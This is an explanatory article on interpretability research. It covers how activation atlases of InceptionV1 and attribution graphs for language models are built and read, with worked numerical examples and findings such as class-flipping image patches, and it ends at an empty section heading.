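# Activation atlases and attribution graphs for understanding neural networks

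## What activation atlases and attribution graphs are

An activation atlas is a two-dimensional map of what one layer of an image-classifying neural network responds to, built from up to a million samples of the layer's internal state. An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal quantities that contributed to a network's output, with arrows showing which ones influenced which. Both are tools of interpretability, the branch of machine learning research into what a trained network has learned and how it computes. People design the network and the training procedure, but training sets the numbers inside it, often billions of them, and nobody writes down what those numbers are for.

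An activation atlas shows what a layer represents across many inputs. It can show, for instance, that a middle layer of an image classifier has separate regions for animal fur, printed text and open water. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), who introduced the atlas in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, acknowledge that it offers no way to link the views of two layers, so it cannot show how one layer's contents arise from another's. An attribution graph shows which internal steps led to an output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) study a language model that completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and use such a graph to trace the answer back to the initials of three words in the prompt. The graph covers only that prompt.

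### The parts of a convolutional network

A neural network is a chain of layers, each made of simple units called neurons. A neuron takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. In image models this function is usually the ReLU, which turns a negative sum into 0 and leaves a positive sum unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation. Suppose a car-detecting neuron takes input from a window detector with activation 2, a wheel detector with activation 3 and a fur detector with activation 1, and its weights for these inputs are 0.5, 1 and −1. The sum is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3, so the activation is 3. If the fur detector's activation rose to 5, the sum would be −1 and the car neuron's activation would be 0.

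A convolutional network applies the same set of neurons at every position in an image. Each of these neurons, applied across all positions, forms a channel. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) picture a layer's output as a cube, with two axes for the position in the image and one for the channel. A layer with 14 by 14 positions and 512 channels produces 100,352 activations for a single image. Slicing the cube at one position gives an activation vector, which holds the values of all 512 channels there. Slicing it at one channel gives a 14-by-14 map of where that neuron fired. Activation atlases use activation vectors, while the attribution graphs that researchers drew for image models in 2019 use channels.

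Both lines of work studied InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), the network that won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet challenge. It sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and learned to do so from about 1.2 million labelled examples. Its nine main blocks of layers run from mixed3a, near the input, to mixed5b, near the output. According to Carter and colleagues, mixed3b responds to textures and simple patterns, mixed4c to things that many classes share, such as eyes, leaves and water, and mixed5b to something close to the classes themselves. A last step turns the activations of mixed5b into 1,000 logits, one score per class, and a standard formula turns these into probabilities. With only two classes, logits of 2 and 1 would give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27.

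### The parts of a transformer

Transformers, the design behind current language models, treat text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token, and each layer then reads the vector and adds to it. In the standard layer that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, the additions come in two steps:

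new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

For example, if the vectors have two numbers each, an embedding of (1, 0), an attention output of (0, 2) and an MLP output of (1, −1) add up to (2, 1) in the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one for every token in its vocabulary, which determine which token is likely to come next. The layers also rescale the vector before using it, which is called normalisation. For a fixed input, this is little more than multiplication by a constant, so the stream is close to a plain sum of the components' outputs. This additivity makes it possible to divide a transformer's output into contributions from its components.

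*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) as processing information within one position and attention layers as moving it between positions. In the text "The capital of France is", for example, the stream at "is" starts with no information about France. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. A head assigns weights that sum to 1 to the current and earlier positions, then adds to the stream a weighted mixture of what it reads there. If a head at "is" gives "France" a weight of 0.9, it copies mostly information about France. An MLP layer can then use that information to make "Paris" a more likely prediction. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a much longer list of neuron values, applies a nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the result by another matrix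 to return it to the stream's length.

### Why single neurons are poor units

The obvious way to describe a network is to list what each neuron detects, and this works well for some neurons. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1 neuron by neuron and found a family of detectors for curves at different angles, and another neuron that responds to dog heads whichever way they face. After thousands of hours of study, they concluded that the typical neuron is understandable or, if it isn't, that some other direction in the space of activations is.

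Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Neuron 55 of layer mixed4e, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualisation can check what drives such a neuron by starting from noise and adjusting an image step by step until it activates the neuron strongly. For neuron 55, this produces whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but nothing that cats and cars have in common. An observer therefore can't tell from the neuron's activation alone whether the picture contains a cat or a car.

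A leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network can represent more features, or properties of the input, than it has neurons. Olah and colleagues found what looks like an example. Layer mixed4c has a neuron dedicated to detecting cars, with windows at the top of its field and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such neuron. Instead, the weights spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They guess that this saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

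*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the geometry with a toy case of three features and two neurons. The features have directions 120 degrees apart in the plane, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, at strength 2, the neurons take the values (2, 0). Each feature is read back by multiplying the neuron values by the matching coordinates of its direction and adding the results. This gives 2, −1 and −1, and a ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, which recovers the input exactly. If the first two features are both present at strength 2, each reads back as 1, half its true value. If all three are present equally, the directions cancel to (0, 0), and no method can distinguish that input from an empty one. The scheme therefore works when features are rare enough that they seldom occur together. The first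 neuron takes part in all three features, so it looks polysemantic when studied alone.

Polysemantic neurons do not necessarily imply superposition, however. If two neurons store two features along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so a rotation recovers both features without loss. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between feature directions, not by how neurons behave. Barez and colleagues add that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can arise even in networks with more neurons than they need. In practice, the cause of polysemanticity matters less than its consequence, which is that the neuron is often the wrong unit to label.

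Atlases and the newer graphs deal with this differently. Carter and colleagues compare neurons to the letters of the alphabet, which are a basis for English but reveal far less than words do about what people express with it. An atlas therefore shows whole activation vectors, the combinations of neurons that real images produce. The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues replace neurons with the units of a transcoder, a separate network trained to reproduce the output of an MLP layer with few units active at a time. The 2019 graphs for image models still use channels as their units, so a single vertex can have the same double meaning as neuron 55.

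### Attribution, and how saturation defeats it

Activations show what a network detected but not what difference it made. Attribution is an estimate of how much one internal quantity contributed to another, or to the output. The simplest version, which *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses throughout, multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output rises as that activation rises:

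attribution = activation × gradient

A neuron with activation 2 and gradient 3 has an attribution of 2 × 3 = 6. If the output depends linearly on the neuron's activation, it would fall by exactly 6 if that activation were set to 0. The attribution of a whole activation vector is the sum of these products over its neurons. For example, activations of 2, 1 and 0 with gradients of 3, −4 and 10 give contributions of 6, −4 and 0, for a total of 2. The output is most sensitive to the last neuron, which has the largest gradient, but that neuron contributes nothing on this input because its activation is 0.

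Multiplying a value by its gradient can fail as an attribution method when the function is not linear. Let the output be f(a) = min(a, 1), which rises with a up to 1 and then stays flat, and let a = 2. At that point a small change in a has no effect, so the gradient is 0 and the attribution is 2 × 0 = 0. Yet setting a to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0, so the method gives no credit to the only input that affects the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) used the same function, written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The gradient violates the minimum requirement they proposed, which is that if two inputs differ in one feature and produce different predictions, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution.

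*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces this failure, called saturation, to the local shape of the function, so any method that examines only the immediate neighbourhood of the input can have this problem. The remedy is to average the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual value. Between a = 0 and a = 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 = 1, the true difference. This requires many gradient computations instead of one, and somebody has to choose the baseline. The atlas article used activation times gradient for its class labels instead of this averaging, so the labels can entirely miss a saturated detector that matters a great deal to a class.

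Averaging along a path also has a problem, because the result depends on the path. Suppose the output is a × b, with a = 2 and b = 3, so that it equals 6. If we start both at zero and raise a first, the output stays at zero until b rises, so b gets credit for all 6. If we raise b first, a gets all the credit. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges this path-dependence and asks whether it might make the whole idea of attribution unsound. It argues that attribution is on firm ground between adjacent layers, where the relation is essentially linear, and reports that path-dependence did not dominate over longer distances in the one network it examined. Ameisen and colleagues instead hold the nonlinear parts of the transformer fixed at the values they took on the prompt, which makes direct effects between transcoder units linear and activation times gradient exact. This is exact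 for the modified model, but whether the original model computes in the same way is a separate question.

### From feature visualisation to two kinds of graph

Activation atlases and attribution graphs both grew out of feature visualisation, which researchers first applied to single neurons, then to combinations of neurons, and then to the combinations that a particular image produces. In 2018 *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* combined these pictures with attribution, including attribution from one hidden layer to the next, but still for one image at a time. The activation atlas of March 2019 went beyond single images by averaging activations over a million of them. A month later, Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) objected in *Summit* that atlases treat activations apart from the learned connections between them, and drew those connections for whole classes of images. In 2020 *Zoom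 In* set out a programme of explaining networks as circuits, meaning features joined by weights. Polysemantic neurons were a major obstacle to that programme, especially in language models, until learned dictionaries of features offered a substitute for neurons. In March 2025 *Circuit Tracing* built its graphs from such features; Shan Carter and Chris Olah co-wrote both this paper and the atlas article. Two months later Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for language models with public weights.

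As a result, the term "attribution graph" now names two different objects. Hohman and colleagues use it for a summary of a class. The vertices are channels of InceptionV1, and the weight of an edge is the number of images in the class for which that connection was among the strongest. Their graph for "tench", a yellow-brown fish, contains a channel for hands holding a fish, fed by channels for scales, fish and people. This suggests that the network has learned to recognise anglers along with their catch, but it does not establish that hands affected the classification of a given photograph.

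An attribution graph, as Ameisen and colleagues use the term, describes one output on one prompt. Its nodes are the transcoder features active on that prompt, the token embeddings, the candidate output tokens, and error terms for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. An edge is a signed contribution, equal to the source's activation times the weight linking it to the target, rather than a count of images as in the class-level graph. In the graph for the acronym DAG, paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the matching initials, and from there to the answer. This graph doesn't show how the model would handle another acronym. Ameisen and colleagues describe the goal of circuit research as finding units and connections that hold across all inputs, and say that their own graphs are valid only locally.

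## How to make an activation atlas

The procedure in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* turns a million photographs into one picture of a layer. It takes one activation vector from each photograph, arranges the vectors on a plane so that similar ones are close together, divides the plane into a grid, averages the vectors in each cell and generates an image from each average. The accompanying notebook, *Simple Activation Atlas*, has working code that makes a smaller atlas of the layer mixed4c and specifies many details that the article doesn't.

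### Collecting the vectors

The first step in making an atlas is choosing a layer. Mixed4c, about halfway through InceptionV1, suits a general overview, while a late layer such as mixed5b is better for questions about particular classes. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) also chose a layer near the middle when they mapped a 24-layer transformer for pathology slides. They used layer 14 because earlier layers mainly encoded low-level features and deeper ones gave increasingly fragmented maps.

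Carter and colleagues then ran a million random images from the ImageNet training set through the network. At mixed4c, each image produces 14 × 14 = 196 activation vectors of 512 values. They kept one vector per image, chosen at random but not from the edges, where boundary effects distort the activations. The million vectors take up about 2 gigabytes at four bytes per value. Keeping all 196 positions would take about 400 gigabytes, and many of the extra vectors would be nearly redundant, since neighbouring positions cover overlapping patches of the image.

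An atlas can only show activations that its sample of images produced, so the choice of images matters as much as the choice of layer. Carter and colleagues used the training set because they wanted to know what the model had learned to recognise. They point out that an atlas made from an unfamiliar dataset would work as an inventory of that dataset. They generally used a million images but found that 100,000, the number used in the notebook, was often enough.

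### Arranging the vectors on a plane

No flat map can preserve all the distances between vectors of 512 values. Even the four corners of a regular tetrahedron, which are all equally far apart, can't be placed on a plane with those distances intact. The two methods that Carter and colleagues consider, t-SNE and UMAP, are therefore designed to keep each point's near neighbours close to it rather than to preserve most distances.

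The older method is t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced. It first converts distances between the original vectors into similarities. In the form that *A Comparative Study of UMAP and Other Dimensionality Reduction Methods* (2026) gives, the similarity of vector j to vector i is

p(j|i) = exp(−d(i,j)² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d(i,k)² / 2σᵢ²)

where d is the distance and the sum runs over all vectors other than i. Suppose that three vectors A, B and C lie on a line at 0, 1 and 3, and that σ is 1. From A, the numerators for B and C are 0.607 and 0.011, so B gets a similarity of 0.98 and C gets 0.02. The width σᵢ varies from vector to vector, so that each has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets that number, called the perplexity, and the notebook suggests 50. Averaging the two directions and dividing by the number of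 vectors gives one value pᵢⱼ for each pair.

Next, t-SNE computes similarities qᵢⱼ between the points on the map, but with 1 / (1 + distance²) in place of the exponential. This function falls off much more slowly. The value 0.011, which the exponential reaches at a distance of 3, corresponds to a distance of about 9.4 on the map. Moderately distant points therefore have room to spread out, which reduces the crowding in the centre of the map that van der Maaten and Hinton wanted to cure. The algorithm then moves the points step by step to reduce the mismatch

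Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

This sum penalises the two possible kinds of error differently. If the map separates two neighbours, with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01, the pair adds 0.23. If it places two distant points side by side, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.1, the pair contributes −0.02. This second error raises the sum only indirectly, because the q values must sum to 1 and other pairs therefore get too little. As a result, t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods much better than the large-scale layout.

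UMAP starts by building a graph. As McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, describe it, the algorithm finds the k nearest neighbours of each vector and gives each neighbour a weight of

w = exp(−(d − ρ) / σ)

where ρ is the distance to the nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour thus always gets a weight of 1, and the algorithm picks σ so that the k weights add up to log₂(k). With four neighbours at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, for example, σ comes out at 0.144 and the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to log₂(4) = 2. If two vectors give each other different weights, say 0.5 and 0.4, UMAP combines them as 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

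It then lays the graph out on the plane. Linked points attract each other in proportion to their weight, and points also repel others that the algorithm picks at random, five for each attraction in the notebook's run. The quantity behind these forces is a cross-entropy, which compares the weight w of each pair with a closeness v on the map that falls from 1 towards 0 as the points move apart:

w log(w / v) + (1 − w) log((1 − w) / (1 − v))

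This is 1.76 both for w = 0.9 and v = 0.1 and for w = 0.1 and v = 0.9, so in theory UMAP penalises false neighbours as heavily as lost ones. That doesn't make its long distances trustworthy, because the graph contains only links between near neighbours and the program computes only a small sample of the repulsions. McInnes, Healy and Melville themselves advise considering other methods when the main interest is large-scale structure.

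Three of the notebook's UMAP settings affect how an atlas looks. The number of neighbours is 20; a smaller number would show finer detail, and a larger number would show more of the broad arrangement. The minimum distance between points is 0.01, which lets them pack densely. The UMAP paper describes this setting as essentially a matter of appearance. The notebook measures distance by the cosine of the angle between vectors, so (3, 0) and (6, 0) count as identical despite their different lengths. This suits an atlas because a vector's direction shows which combination of neurons is active, while its length shows only how strongly they are active.

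In 2018, speed was a strong argument for UMAP. The paper *UMAP* reports that UMAP took 87 seconds on 70,000 images of handwritten digits with 784 values each, a dataset similar in size to the notebook's. A standard t-SNE program took 1,450 seconds and a faster one took 292. On three million word vectors, UMAP took about 200 minutes and t-SNE took several days. This argument has since weakened. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) note that current t-SNE programs handle tens of millions of points. They say the main remaining difference is that UMAP pulls points together more strongly, which makes its clusters tighter and more distinct, whereas t-SNE brings out smaller groups. In their comparison on four datasets, t-SNE preserved local structure best. Carter and colleagues used UMAP for whole layers and consider both methods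 reasonable, but warn that the two can produce different atlases from the same vectors.

### Laying the grid and averaging

The layout has far too many points to inspect one by one, so the notebook groups them into a grid. It first finds the 1st and 99th percentiles along each axis, adds a margin of about a tenth of the range, and moves any point farther out onto the border. This keeps a few stray points from stretching the map, but they stay in the data and end up in the outermost cells. The notebook then scales the layout to a unit square and divides it into 20 × 20 cells, so a point at (0.37, 0.82) falls into the eighth column and the seventeenth row.

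For each cell with more than ten vectors, the notebook then averages the original 512-value vectors, not their positions on the map. It leaves the other cells blank. The published atlases can also size each cell by the number of vectors it contains, so readers can distinguish common activations from rare ones.

Carter and colleagues compare the size of the grid to the width of the bars in a histogram. Large cells can hide important features in their averages, and small ones contain too few vectors. With 100,000 vectors, a 20 × 20 grid has an average of 250 per cell. A 100 × 100 grid would have only 10, and the notebook would leave many of its cells blank, but a sample of a million would raise the average to 100. A bigger sample is therefore mainly useful for making a finer map. In some of Carter and colleagues' interactive atlases, the grid changes with the zoom level, so that cells split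 as the viewer zooms in.

Carter and colleagues tried forming the groups with k-means and two other clustering methods, but judged the resulting images worse and harder to interpret. K-means, the best-known clustering algorithm, divides the vectors into k groups around k centres and keeps moving the centres until each is the average of its group. This places the centres close to clusters of real activations, which cutting squares out of a distorted map does not guarantee. But Carter and colleagues also wanted an atlas that viewers could zoom, which requires groups that split without changing place.

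They say their judgement of the images was subjective, and there is some evidence that k-means finds directions that make sense to people. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024), Hamblin, Saha and colleagues used k-means centres from three layers of InceptionV1 as features and showed 48 participants photographs that strongly activated each feature. In all three layers, the participants were good at picking out another photograph that strongly activated the same feature. But they saw real photographs, not generated images, so the experiment doesn't settle which method makes the better atlas.

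### Turning an average into an image

A viewer can't interpret a list of 512 averages. One solution is to show photographs that produced similar vectors, and Andrej Karpathy's 2014 maps of network activations were arrangements of photographs. But a photograph contains much besides what the layer responded to. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) argues that generating an image from scratch helps to separate what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it. An atlas generates its images by feature inversion.

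As in any feature visualisation, the program starts from noise and changes the image, not the network's weights. At each step it runs the image through the network as far as mixed4c and scores how well the activation vector at the centre matches the cell's average. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the score, and adjusts the image slightly in that direction. The notebook repeats this 512 times for each 80-pixel-wide image.

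Without further constraints, the result is mostly noise, made up of fine, meaningless patterns that strongly excite the network. *Feature Visualization* attributes these patterns partly to layers that skip positions or pool several into one, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. One remedy is to transform the image at random before each step, so that a pattern survives only if it still excites the network after the change. The notebook shifts the image by a few pixels, rotates it by up to 20 degrees and rescales it to between about 0.67 and 1.03 times its size. An ear detector still responds to a dog's ear after these changes, but not to a pattern that depends on the exact alignment of pixels.

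The notebook also describes the image as a sum of waves with separated colour components, instead of as a grid of pixels. The same images remain possible, but the steps no longer favour fine detail so strongly. Confining the search to images from a second network, trained to produce realistic pictures, would be a stronger remedy. This gives the most photographic results, but *Feature Visualization* warns that it can be unclear which parts of a picture come from the model under study and which from the image generator. That is a serious drawback for an atlas, which is meant to show what the model under study represents.

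What the program maximises also needs care. Let h be the activation vector of the generated image and v the target. The usual choice is the dot product h·v, which multiplies matching values and adds up the results. Carter and colleagues use

score = (h·v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (|h||v|)ⁿ

where |h| is the length of h. This equals the dot product multiplied n times by the cosine of the angle between h and v. Take n = 2 and v = (1, 0), a target in which only the first neuron is active, and compare two candidate images:

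- An image with h = (4, 4) has a dot product of 4 and a length of √32, so its score is 4³ / 32 = 2.
- An image with h = (3, 0) has a dot product of 3 and a length of 3, so its score is 3³ / 9 = 3.

The image (4, 4) scores higher than (3, 0) under the plain dot product, although the target lacks half of what (4, 4) contains. With the modified score, (3, 0) ranks higher, and it contains only what the target contains. In general, a vector 45 degrees off target must be 1.4 times as long as an aligned one to match its score under the dot product, 2.8 times as long with n = 2, and 5.7 times with n = 4, the notebook's setting.

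Hamblin and colleagues point out that if we maximise the cosine alone, an image could score highly while hardly activating the network. For example, the cosine of (0.01, 0) with the target is 1. Multiplying by the dot product prevents this, since (0.01, 0) then scores only 0.01. If the exponent n is odd, then n + 1 is even, and a vector pointing directly away from the target scores as well as one pointing towards it. An even n avoids this problem, and the notebook also stops the cosine from falling below 0.1.

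The last ingredient is whitening, which corrects for the fact that some neurons usually have much larger activations than others and that many rise and fall together. The notebook multiplies the target by a matrix S, the inverse of the table of average products of each pair of neurons' activations. Ignore correlations and suppose that the squared activations of two neurons average 100 and 1. A cell average of (10, 2) then becomes (10/100, 2/1) = (0.1, 2). The second neuron now dominates because its value was twice its usual size, while the first neuron's was its usual size. The resulting image exaggerates what is unusual about the cell's average. Carter and colleagues found that whitening can improve the images but say they don't fully understand why.

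Gustav and colleagues instead minimise the squared distance between h and v, which is smallest when h matches v in both length and direction. If v = (1, 0), the vector (3, 0) has an error of 4, while (1, 0.5) has an error of only 0.25, so a large excess in length is penalised more than a small component in another direction.

Inversion accounts for much of the computation. A full 20 × 20 grid at 512 steps per image requires 204,800 passes forwards and backwards through the network, compared with 100,000 forward passes to collect the vectors. A full 100 × 100 grid would need more than five million passes forwards and backwards. Carter and colleagues say a whole atlas takes between several minutes and several hours to make.

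### Labelling the cells

Each cell also gets a label, the class it most supports. For every sampled vector, Carter and colleagues compute the attribution to each of the 1,000 logits as activation times gradient. They then average each logit's attributions over the cell and choose the class with the highest average. Suppose a cell contains two vectors, with attributions of 3 and −1 to "lakeside" and of 1 and 2 to "hippopotamus". The averages are 1 and 1.5, so the label is "hippopotamus", even though the largest single attribution was to "lakeside".

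The gradient for each vector comes from the photograph in which it occurred, so the label reflects an average over many contexts. It is neither the attribution of the generated image nor the most common class among the photographs. The attributions are exact at mixed5b because the remaining step to the logits is linear. At earlier layers they are approximations. A texture also supports different classes in different contexts, so the averages at these layers can be so small that the top class is nearly arbitrary.

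InceptionV1 needs one more adjustment because its max-pooling steps pass on only the largest of several neighbouring activations. The ordinary gradient assigns all the credit to that activation and changes abruptly when a different one becomes the largest. Carter and colleagues instead use a method from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that divides the credit in proportion to the activations. For example, activations of 6, 3 and 1 get shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 instead of 1, 0 and 0. The resulting labels are less noisy, but they describe a slightly altered network.

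### Atlases of one class, two classes or one feature

An atlas of a whole layer contains far more than a reader needs to study a single class. The simplest way to focus on that class is to keep the map and set each cell's opacity by its attribution to the class. A class activation atlas instead discards the vectors that have little relevance to the class and arranges the rest in a new layout. Carter and colleagues describe two ways to choose which vectors to keep. The rank filter keeps a vector if it supports the class more than any other, however weakly. The magnitude filter keeps a vector if it supports the class strongly, even if it supports another class more. The table applies both filters to invented attributions for the class "snorkel", with a magnitude threshold of 1.

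| Vector | Attribution to "snorkel" | Highest attribution to another class | Rank filter | Magnitude filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 0.3 | 0.2 | keeps | discards |
| Fish | 2 | 5 | discards | keeps |
| Diving mask | 6 | 1 | keeps | keeps |

The rank filter thus suits a reader who wants to see faint backgrounds typical of the class, and the magnitude filter suits one looking for evidence that the class shares with other classes. One can also combine the two filters. After filtering, the procedure is the same as before, except that Carter and colleagues generally got better results from t-SNE than from UMAP. They suspect the reason is that so few vectors remain.

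To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues plotted each vector horizontally by the difference between its attributions to the two classes. They used t-SNE only for the vertical position, to group similar vectors. A vector with attributions of 5 to "snorkel" and 2 to "scuba diver" lies 3 units from the middle, on the snorkel side. One with attributions of 5 and 4.9 lies almost in the middle, although both attributions are high. The horizontal direction therefore has a definite meaning, unlike any direction in an ordinary atlas. They used these plots to find objects that changed a photograph's classification when pasted into it.

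Hamblin and colleagues adapted the atlas to a single feature inside the network, such as a curve detector. They wanted to understand inhibition, in which negative weights keep a feature from responding to the wrong images. Their atlas maps attribution vectors instead of activation vectors. An attribution vector lists how much each neuron in the preceding layer raised or lowered the feature's activation. Two images lie close together on the atlas if those neurons affect the feature in similar ways for both.

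Hamblin and colleagues began with 100,000 training images and kept the 10,000 with the longest attribution vectors. Length is a better criterion here than the feature's value. Attributions of 5 and −4 add up to 1, as do attributions of 1 and 0, but the first pair has a length of 6.4 and the second a length of 1. Only the first image shows excitation and inhibition opposing each other. They then applied UMAP, the grid and the averaging as before. For the inversion, they dropped the minus signs from each average so that one image could show both what excites the feature and what inhibits it. They then ran each generated image back through the network and coloured its border according to how strongly the feature responded. An ordinary atlas lacks this step, so its reader can't tell from the picture whether an inversion succeeded.

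This variant depends on attributions that add up to roughly the feature's actual value. Hamblin and colleagues tested this for 20 randomly chosen logits and found an almost perfect correlation between the summed attributions and the actual values at most layers. The correlation was much weaker for pixels and in networks with batch normalisation, a common rescaling step. Superposition, in which unrelated features share neurons, is a harder problem because an image can then excite and inhibit a feature at the same time without containing anything relevant to it. In the deeper layers of InceptionV1, they found that the same images tended to have large attributions to many features, as expected under superposition. A cell in such an atlas may therefore show interference between features instead of a mechanism that makes the feature selective.

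## What atlases show about an image classifier

### The middle of the network

Mixed4c is the easiest atlas to read because most of its pictures show things a person can name. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes it region by region. The top left shows animal heads, with the eyes, noses and fur of mammals in general rather than of particular species. Further down, the pictures show the backs of four-legged animals, then legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then ground alone. The ground changes to sand and rock, then to beaches and open water. The opposite side has printed text, with people above it. Round fruit, mostly sorted by colour, lies between the people and the animals.

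The water cells show no animals, but many of them support class labels such as "starfish", "stingray" or "hippopotamus", so water is apparently evidence for animals that live in it. These labels are mixed in with "lakeside", which suggests that the layer hardly distinguishes lakes from the sea. ImageNet has very few classes for people, but the cells that show people support labels for things people hold, wear or do, such as "hammer", "bow tie" and "basketball". Skin colour barely varies in these cells, and Carter and colleagues suspect that the training photographs are the reason.

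Some paths across the map also seem to track a property of the images. One path through the fruit follows the size and number of fruits, and one through the people runs from a single person to a crowd. A path through the plants runs from sharp to blurry, which might help the network judge size, since close-ups of insects tend to have blurry leaves in the background. But Carter and colleagues drew these paths on the finished map, so they don't know what route each one takes through the original space of 512 values.

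### From textures to classes

Comparing the same subject at several layers shows how the network's representation of it changes with depth. For "cabbage", the relevant cells at mixed3b show generic green textures. At mixed4c they clearly show leaves, but the leaves could belong to any plant. At mixed5b the leaves curl into round heads.

Broader regions change in a similar way. Mixed4a has one vague mammal-like area. In mixed4b, people and animals are separate, with some fruit and other food between them. The regions become narrower and more distinct up to mixed4e. Mixed4b places fabrics with similar textures near each other, while later layers contain particular garments. Mixed4b also has detectors for text and patterns, which mixed5a appears to use to distinguish menus, crossword puzzles and rulers.

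New concepts also seem to form out of old ones. At mixed4c, sand and water occupy separate cells, and both strongly support "sandbar". At mixed5b, a single cell shows the two together. The later layer may have a feature for sandbars, but a simpler explanation is that its vectors cover larger patches of the photograph, which are more likely to contain both sand and water. If sand has the direction (1, 0) and water has (0, 1), a patch with both would give (1, 1), and its inversion would look like a sandbar even if the layer represented only sand and water. An atlas can't distinguish these cases because it shows whole vectors without separating them into their component directions. Carter and colleagues list this loss of compositional structure as a limitation.

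### Fireboats and streetcars

The class "fireboat" shows how a prediction can draw on parts that several classes share. At layer mixed5b, the cells that support this class look much like a fireboat. Three layers earlier, at mixed4d, they form three separate clusters that show windows, cranes and water. Carter and colleagues summarise this as "Windows + crane + water = 'fireboat'".

The window cluster strongly supports "fireboat" but supports "streetcar" even more. The two classes differ mainly in their surroundings, which are water for fireboats and buildings for streetcars. The invented attributions below show how this can work.

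| Content of the photograph | Attribution to "fireboat" | Attribution to "streetcar" |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 3 | 4 |
| Crane | 2 | 0 |
| Water | 2 | −1 |
| Buildings | −1 | 2 |

A photograph with windows, a crane and water gets a score of 7 for "fireboat" and 3 for "streetcar". One with windows and buildings gets 2 for "fireboat" and 6 for "streetcar". The windows favour "streetcar" in both photographs, but the crane and water outweigh them in the first.

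Real attributions at mixed4d are approximations and don't add up this neatly. Carter and colleagues say they cherry-picked the cells for this comparison. The equation describes which cells have high attributions. Testing the equation would require removing the crane from photographs of fireboats and measuring how far the logit fell.

Class activation atlases, which omit everything irrelevant to one class, often show surroundings as well as the object. Google's announcement, also titled *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, gives several examples. The atlas for "red fox" has pointed ears and white snouts, but also woods and snow. The one for "ibex" has horns, brown fur and rocky hillsides, and the one for "artichoke" includes purple flowers, presumably the plant's own. These associations are unsurprising, so the cells that seem to have no connection with the class are more informative.

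### From the map to a prediction

Carter and colleagues found such cells by comparing pairs of similar classes. When they compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver", the snorkel side had clear tubes and bird-like creatures. The scuba side had shark-like creatures and something round, shiny and metallic, which also strongly supported "steam locomotive". They guessed that the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. To test this, they pasted an object that looked like the metallic picture into a photograph of a snorkeller and checked whether the classification scores shifted towards "scuba diver".

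In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", one cell on the shark side seemed to respond both to the red stitching of a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. The same detector appeared in the shark's class atlas at mixed5b, where it supported the classes for many kinds of balls, most strongly "baseball". This suggested that adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale could make the classifier label it a great white shark. When Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball into such a photograph, the top class did change to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

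The effect of size makes sense if enlarging the ball adds evidence for "baseball" faster than for "great white shark". Suppose the photograph starts with logits of 10 for "grey whale", 9 for "great white shark" and 2 for "baseball". A small ball that adds 2 to the shark and 5 to the baseball gives 10, 11 and 7, so the classifier picks the shark. A large one that adds 3 and 12 gives 10, 12 and 14, so it picks the baseball. The shark's logit has to rise only a little to pass the whale's because the photograph already contains much of what the two animals have in common.

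In a comparison of "frying pan" with "wok", noodles appeared on the wok side and strongly supported "carbonara". Pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan lowered the score for the original class less than the earlier patches had. Carter and colleagues point out that the noodle cells lay closer to the middle of the plot, so their attributions to the two classes differed less. They suspect that the training set had more pictures of noodles in woks than in frying pans. If so, the model associates noodles with woks because they appear together, not because they look alike, as a baseball and a shark's mouth do.

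### Testing the patches on many photographs

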